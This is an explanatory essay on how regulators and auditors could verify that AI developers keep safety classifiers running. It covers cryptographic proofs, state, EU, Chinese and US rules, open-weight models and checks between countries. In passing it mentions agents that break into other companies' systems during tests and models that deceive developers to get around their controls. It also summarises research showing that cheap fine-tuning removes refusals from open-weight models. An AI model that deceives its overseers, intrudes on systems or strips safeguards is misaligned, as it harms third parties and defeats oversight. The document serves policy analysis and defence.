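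Among zero-knowledge systems, zkLLM relies on pairings, a technique based on elliptic curves, while FlashProve and Sable rely mainly on hash functions. The companies say NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected, and one of those standards builds signatures entirely from hash functions. This is somewhat reassuring about hashing in general, although FlashProve and Sable use different hash functions from that standard. Until the companies name the algorithms, it would be sensible to prefer hash-based proofs and to avoid hardware whose signature method cannot be updated.

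### How close this is to practice

FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held a workshop with more than 100 researchers and engineers on 17 May 2026. According to the workshop summary, many of the approaches discussed were not yet ready to deploy at scale, but stronger assurance was becoming technically feasible. Proving which version of a model is running seemed achievable with current methods. It also seemed commercially useful, because it protects a company against insiders who tamper with its model. The summary described real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible "in coming years".

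FlashProve came out less than six months later and supports that optimism. Anthropic called it "intermediate progress" in its release, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. That description is fair, because the team tested it on a published model, not on Claude, and on requests of about a thousand tokens. An agent on a long task may use far more.

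Recomputation is closer to use, at least for an auditor who already works inside the company. Workshop participants heard about a prototype that can handle variation in recomputed results, and about ways to log a model's inputs and outputs securely for later sampling. A developer could start hashing its classifier and its records now, and let the auditor recompute a few thousand scores a month. The auditor would still have to trust the company that the records were complete, but the company could no longer rewrite them undetected after she had chosen her sample.

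## Could a regulator confirm that every developer complies?

Audits and cryptographic proofs work only for developers that cooperate. To confirm that every developer runs adequate safeguards, a regulator would need to know who all the developers are and have the legal power to inspect each one. As of December 2026, no regulator has both, though the European Commission comes closest.

### What the laws require

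The table compares five sets of rules on whether a safeguard must exist, whether the developer must disclose it, and whether anyone else must check it.

| Rules | Must exist? | Must be disclosed? | Must someone else check? | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, in force since January 2026 | As the company's own framework provides | Yes, with redactions | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
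| New York, from 1 January 2027 | As the company's own framework provides | Yes, with redactions | No | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Illinois, from 1 January 2027, with audits a year later | As the company's own framework provides | Yes, with redactions | Yes, every year | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| European Union, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Yes, for the most capable models | Mainly to the Commission | The Commission can | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
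| China, since August 2023 | Yes, for services offered to the public | To the regulator | The regulator can inspect | Correction orders and suspension, plus fines under other laws |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company deals with catastrophic risk, such as a model helping to cause an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. But the law sets no minimum standard for the safeguards, so a company that promises a weak classifier can comply by running one.

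The law does give the state some ways to discover that a developer has not followed its framework. A large developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about following its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Employees who manage the risk of serious incidents can also report violations to the attorney general, and the developer may not retaliate against them.

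Developers must report loss of control over a model as an incident only if it causes death or injury, so the Hugging Face break-in would not have qualified on that ground. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of these duties and shortens the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours. It also requires large developers to register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and the state will publish a list of those registered. A regulator could start from this list, but a company that fails to register faces a fine of only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, on top of any other penalties.

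The new office that will run the register is very small and made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). But the office can write rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so it could demand more evidence about safeguards without a new law. The state's attorney general has also announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

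Illinois was the first state to require an outside audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says the audits begin in 2028. Under the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with its duties, which include following its own framework. The auditor can confirm that a classifier promised in the framework is running, but does not have to decide whether the promised safeguards are adequate. State officials receive the report with the company's redactions, so they may see less than the auditor did.

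The fines in all three states are low. The framework duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. If a company spends $1 billion a year running its models and classifiers add 1% to that, switching off the classifiers saves $10 million a year. Bad publicity and lawsuits will probably deter companies more than the fines do.

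The EU's AI Act is stricter because the law itself requires companies to control risk. A company whose general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" must test the model, including by attacking it, and reduce the risks it finds. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Companies can show compliance by following the voluntary 2025 Code of Practice, which calls for outside evaluators in most cases.

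The EU's rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model and order the company to fix problems (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai, 2026). The EU AI Act allows the Commission to request source code for an evaluation, so its staff could trace a classifier's routes much as an inside auditor would. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

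The Commission's main problem is a lack of staff. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect. If the unit gave each company a team the size of METR's at Anthropic, it could cover six companies, with no staff left for other work. Brando Benifei, who led work on the Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. The AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

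China sets numerical limits on refusals, which a regulator can check far more easily than a promise to manage risk. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services require services offered to the public that could influence opinion to pass a security assessment and register with the government. Under TC260-003, a 2024 technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of acceptable ones.

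The Chinese standard is a poor template for preventing weapons misuse, however. Much of it concerns political and other prohibited content, and the measures do not cover models that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad. A 5% failure rate would also be far too high. If attempts were independent, 14 attempts would give an attacker a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

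### The US federal government

The federal government has so far acted mostly through powers that Congress granted for other purposes. An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework", explicitly not a licensing requirement, that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that these actions amount to a licensing system in practice.

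Export controls take effect much faster than fines, and the government can use them before a model does any harm. But they are a poor way to verify safeguards across the industry, because there is no public standard that every developer must meet. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the government required the same safeguards from Anthropic's competitors.

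CBS News reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI and was seeking documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. According to Axios, the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC would have a strong deception case against a company that told customers a filter was running when its own logs showed otherwise, but a much weaker case against a company that had promised nothing.

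The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, is the most detailed proposal for a federal system. It would require annual audits of developers that had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Those with revenue above $5 billion and development spending of at least $10 billion would also have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department.

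The licensed verifier would have a much more useful job than the Illinois auditor. It would judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate, as well as whether the company follows its own plan, and would report to the government and the company simultaneously at least every six months. The government could see the full report. It could also revoke the verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Fines could reach $1 million for each day of a violation.

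The bill's definition of "adequate" is weak because it requires only that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings $100 billion in benefits a year and has a 1% annual chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, so the model would pass, although few people would call a 1% chance of such a disaster acceptable.

The Secretary of Commerce could also issue emergency orders against models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could depend on whether specified safeguards are present. For example, the government could forbid a company to offer a model unless its biology classifier was running. To keep offering the model, the company would then have to prove that the classifier was on.

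### Finding every developer

All three state laws and the FRONTIER Act define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That is roughly what 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips could do in six months at typical efficiency. The number of operations used to train a model has the advantage of being known before anyone tests the model, but a regulator mostly has to take the developer's word for it.

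Training computation is also an imperfect guide to danger. A common estimate multiplies the parameters a model uses for each token by the number of training tokens, and then by six. For DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese open-weight model from 2024, this gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

This is a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Developers are also learning to get the same ability from less computation, so a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of dangerous models. The California Legislature conceded that models from smaller companies, or behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. It told state officials to review the definitions every year and to prefer ones that outsiders can verify. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, which seems a mistake.

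Revenue thresholds create a different gap. A well-funded start-up could train one of the world's most capable models before it earned $500 million in a year. California would still require it to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but not to have a safety framework. The FRONTIER Act's lower revenue threshold would cover more such companies, but it would still exclude a company with almost no revenue, even if that company had spent billions.

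A regulator may be unable to enforce the law against a foreign developer, even when the law applies to it. New York's act covers any frontier model that operates even partly in the state, and the EU's rules apply to foreign companies that offer models in Europe. If such a company has customers or offices there, the regulator can threaten its business. If it only publishes model weights on the internet from another country, the regulator may have nobody to fine, and people can keep downloading copies from other sites.

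Resellers are even harder to cover. The American state laws impose duties on whoever trained the model, so a company that hosts somebody else's open-weight model without filters is usually not a "frontier developer". In the EU, a company that modifies a model can become responsible for it, but the Commission's guidelines generally set the threshold at a third of the computation used to train the original, and removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

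Regulators could find more of these gaps by sharing what they know. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Illinois lawmakers estimated that their state, California and New York make up about 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so even three cooperating states would have considerable influence. However, the shared reports would come only from companies the states had already identified.

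### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are the easiest to inspect, because an inspector can download the same file as everyone else and study it for months without the developer's permission. They are also the hardest to control, since nobody can fix the copies already in use if the inspector finds a dangerous flaw.

People can also remove the refusals that the developer trained into the model. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish did this with one GPU and less than $200. Their altered version of Meta's largest Llama 2 model refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two tests. A regulator that confirmed that the original model refused harmful requests would have learned very little about what people could do with it.

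Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive such changes. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues trained models to resist retraining and reported that the protection withstood many of their attacks. Later that year, Qi, Wei and colleagues showed in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that small changes to the attacks could defeat it. A developer that tests its own tamper-resistant safeguard can therefore easily overestimate how well it resists attacks.

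Deleting dangerous material before training has worked better, because the attacker has to teach the model something it never learned. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens. Those models had only 6.9 billion parameters, so by the same estimate as before, the retraining took about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. One H100 could do that in about nine hours, for perhaps $30. The attacker would also need to collect suitable text, which may be harder. Still, the experiment does not show that the protection would stop a group with thousands of dollars to spend.

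A regulator therefore has to check an open-weight model before its release. The FRONTIER Act would help because it counts publishing a model's weights as a change that requires a new risk assessment. The regulator could give expert testers the final weights, a month, and $100,000 of computing, and allow publication only if they could not make the model much more dangerous than models already available. The regulator would have to leave a wide margin for better attacks in future, since it could never recall the model.

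Such a rule would reduce the benefits of open-weight models. Companies and universities use these models for private data and for research that closed products do not allow, and publishing the weights lets outsiders find problems that the developer missed. A rule that covered only models with a new dangerous ability would preserve most of these benefits.

### Checking between countries

A national regulator cannot inspect a foreign company's servers without that country's cooperation. Scher and Thiergart examine how governments could verify an agreement about AI when they suspect each other of cheating. Inspectors would visit declared data centres, count the AI chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because few factories make the chips and a developer can spread one training run across several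 sites.

Future chips could also report where they are. Servers in known places would send signals to a chip and time its replies. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds would put the chip no more than 300 kilometres from the server. The method fails if somebody extracts the chip's secret key and uses it to answer from another machine.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can check for large training runs. One promising method restricts the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside the group. That would make it hard to combine many groups for training, because they would need to exchange huge amounts of data. Each group could still answer users' questions, since sending text requires very little data.

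Restricting chips to prevent large training runs is much less useful for verifying safeguards, which work mainly while a model is in use. The restricted chips can still run models that answer people. A group of 128 chips could comply with a ban on large training runs while serving a model with every classifier turned off. Chip records can show how much computing a company used to answer requests, but not whether it filtered the answers.

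Scher and Thiergart think a model's use is hard to monitor because inspectors would have to know about every copy. They suggest keeping the weights inside a data centre with strong security and watching that data centre closely. Inspectors could compare the model with the version their governments had tested and recompute a sample of its answers. This could work for a closed model in a few large facilities, but not for an open-weight model that fits on a single server.

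Most of the technical methods would need years of development, but physical inspections, staff interviews and whistleblower protections could begin as soon as governments agreed to them. These simpler methods are also better suited to verifying safeguards. For example, an engineer could report that their company switches off its classifier at night, which an inspector could not learn by counting chips.

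Governments have not agreed to anything this demanding. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, they committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents. The declaration has no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

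The promise to share alerts could be useful, since a developer that hears about another company's incident can check its own systems for the same problem. The promise to test is as vague as the ones in companies' own policies, so nobody could verify that developers kept it.

### Does the weakest model decide how safe everyone is?

Even if regulators confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had excellent safeguards on all their models, a person who wanted help with a weapon could still use a model that nobody had checked. If the weakest accessible model determines overall safety, the inspections may achieve very little.

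The argument is right about abilities that are already widely available, because a filter on Claude then stops only people who do not know about the alternative or cannot use it. For newer abilities, safeguards on the leading models still provide the delay that AISI calls an "adaptation buffer".

The value of that delay is easy to estimate from an assumed rate of harm. In the earlier example, an unprotected model adds ten successful attacks a year. If the best open-weight models are six months behind, perfect safeguards on all the closed models prevent five attacks. If one closed developer is only two months behind and has no safeguards, the other developers' safeguards prevent fewer than two. Bringing that developer into compliance would prevent more than three further attacks.

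Defenders can gain more if they use the delay to prepare. If six months of preparation halved the number of successful attacks afterwards, it would prevent another five every year. Such a reduction is far more plausible for attacks that exploit software flaws than for attacks that use a new pathogen.

To prevent misuse, a regulator needs to closely check every developer whose model can do something dangerous that no unprotected model can yet do, and can check other developers less closely. There are probably few such developers at any time, but the list can change with each release, so the regulator would have to identify them by testing models' abilities instead of relying on revenue or training computation.

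The weakest-model argument does not apply to most unsanctioned conduct, because such conduct does not depend on someone seeking out the least protected model. An agent that breaks into another company's systems during a test is one example. If developers that run 80% of the world's agents halved their agents' rate of such incidents, the total would fall by about 40%, assuming all agents started with the same rate. Each additional developer that complies therefore reduces this kind of harm, even if others never comply.
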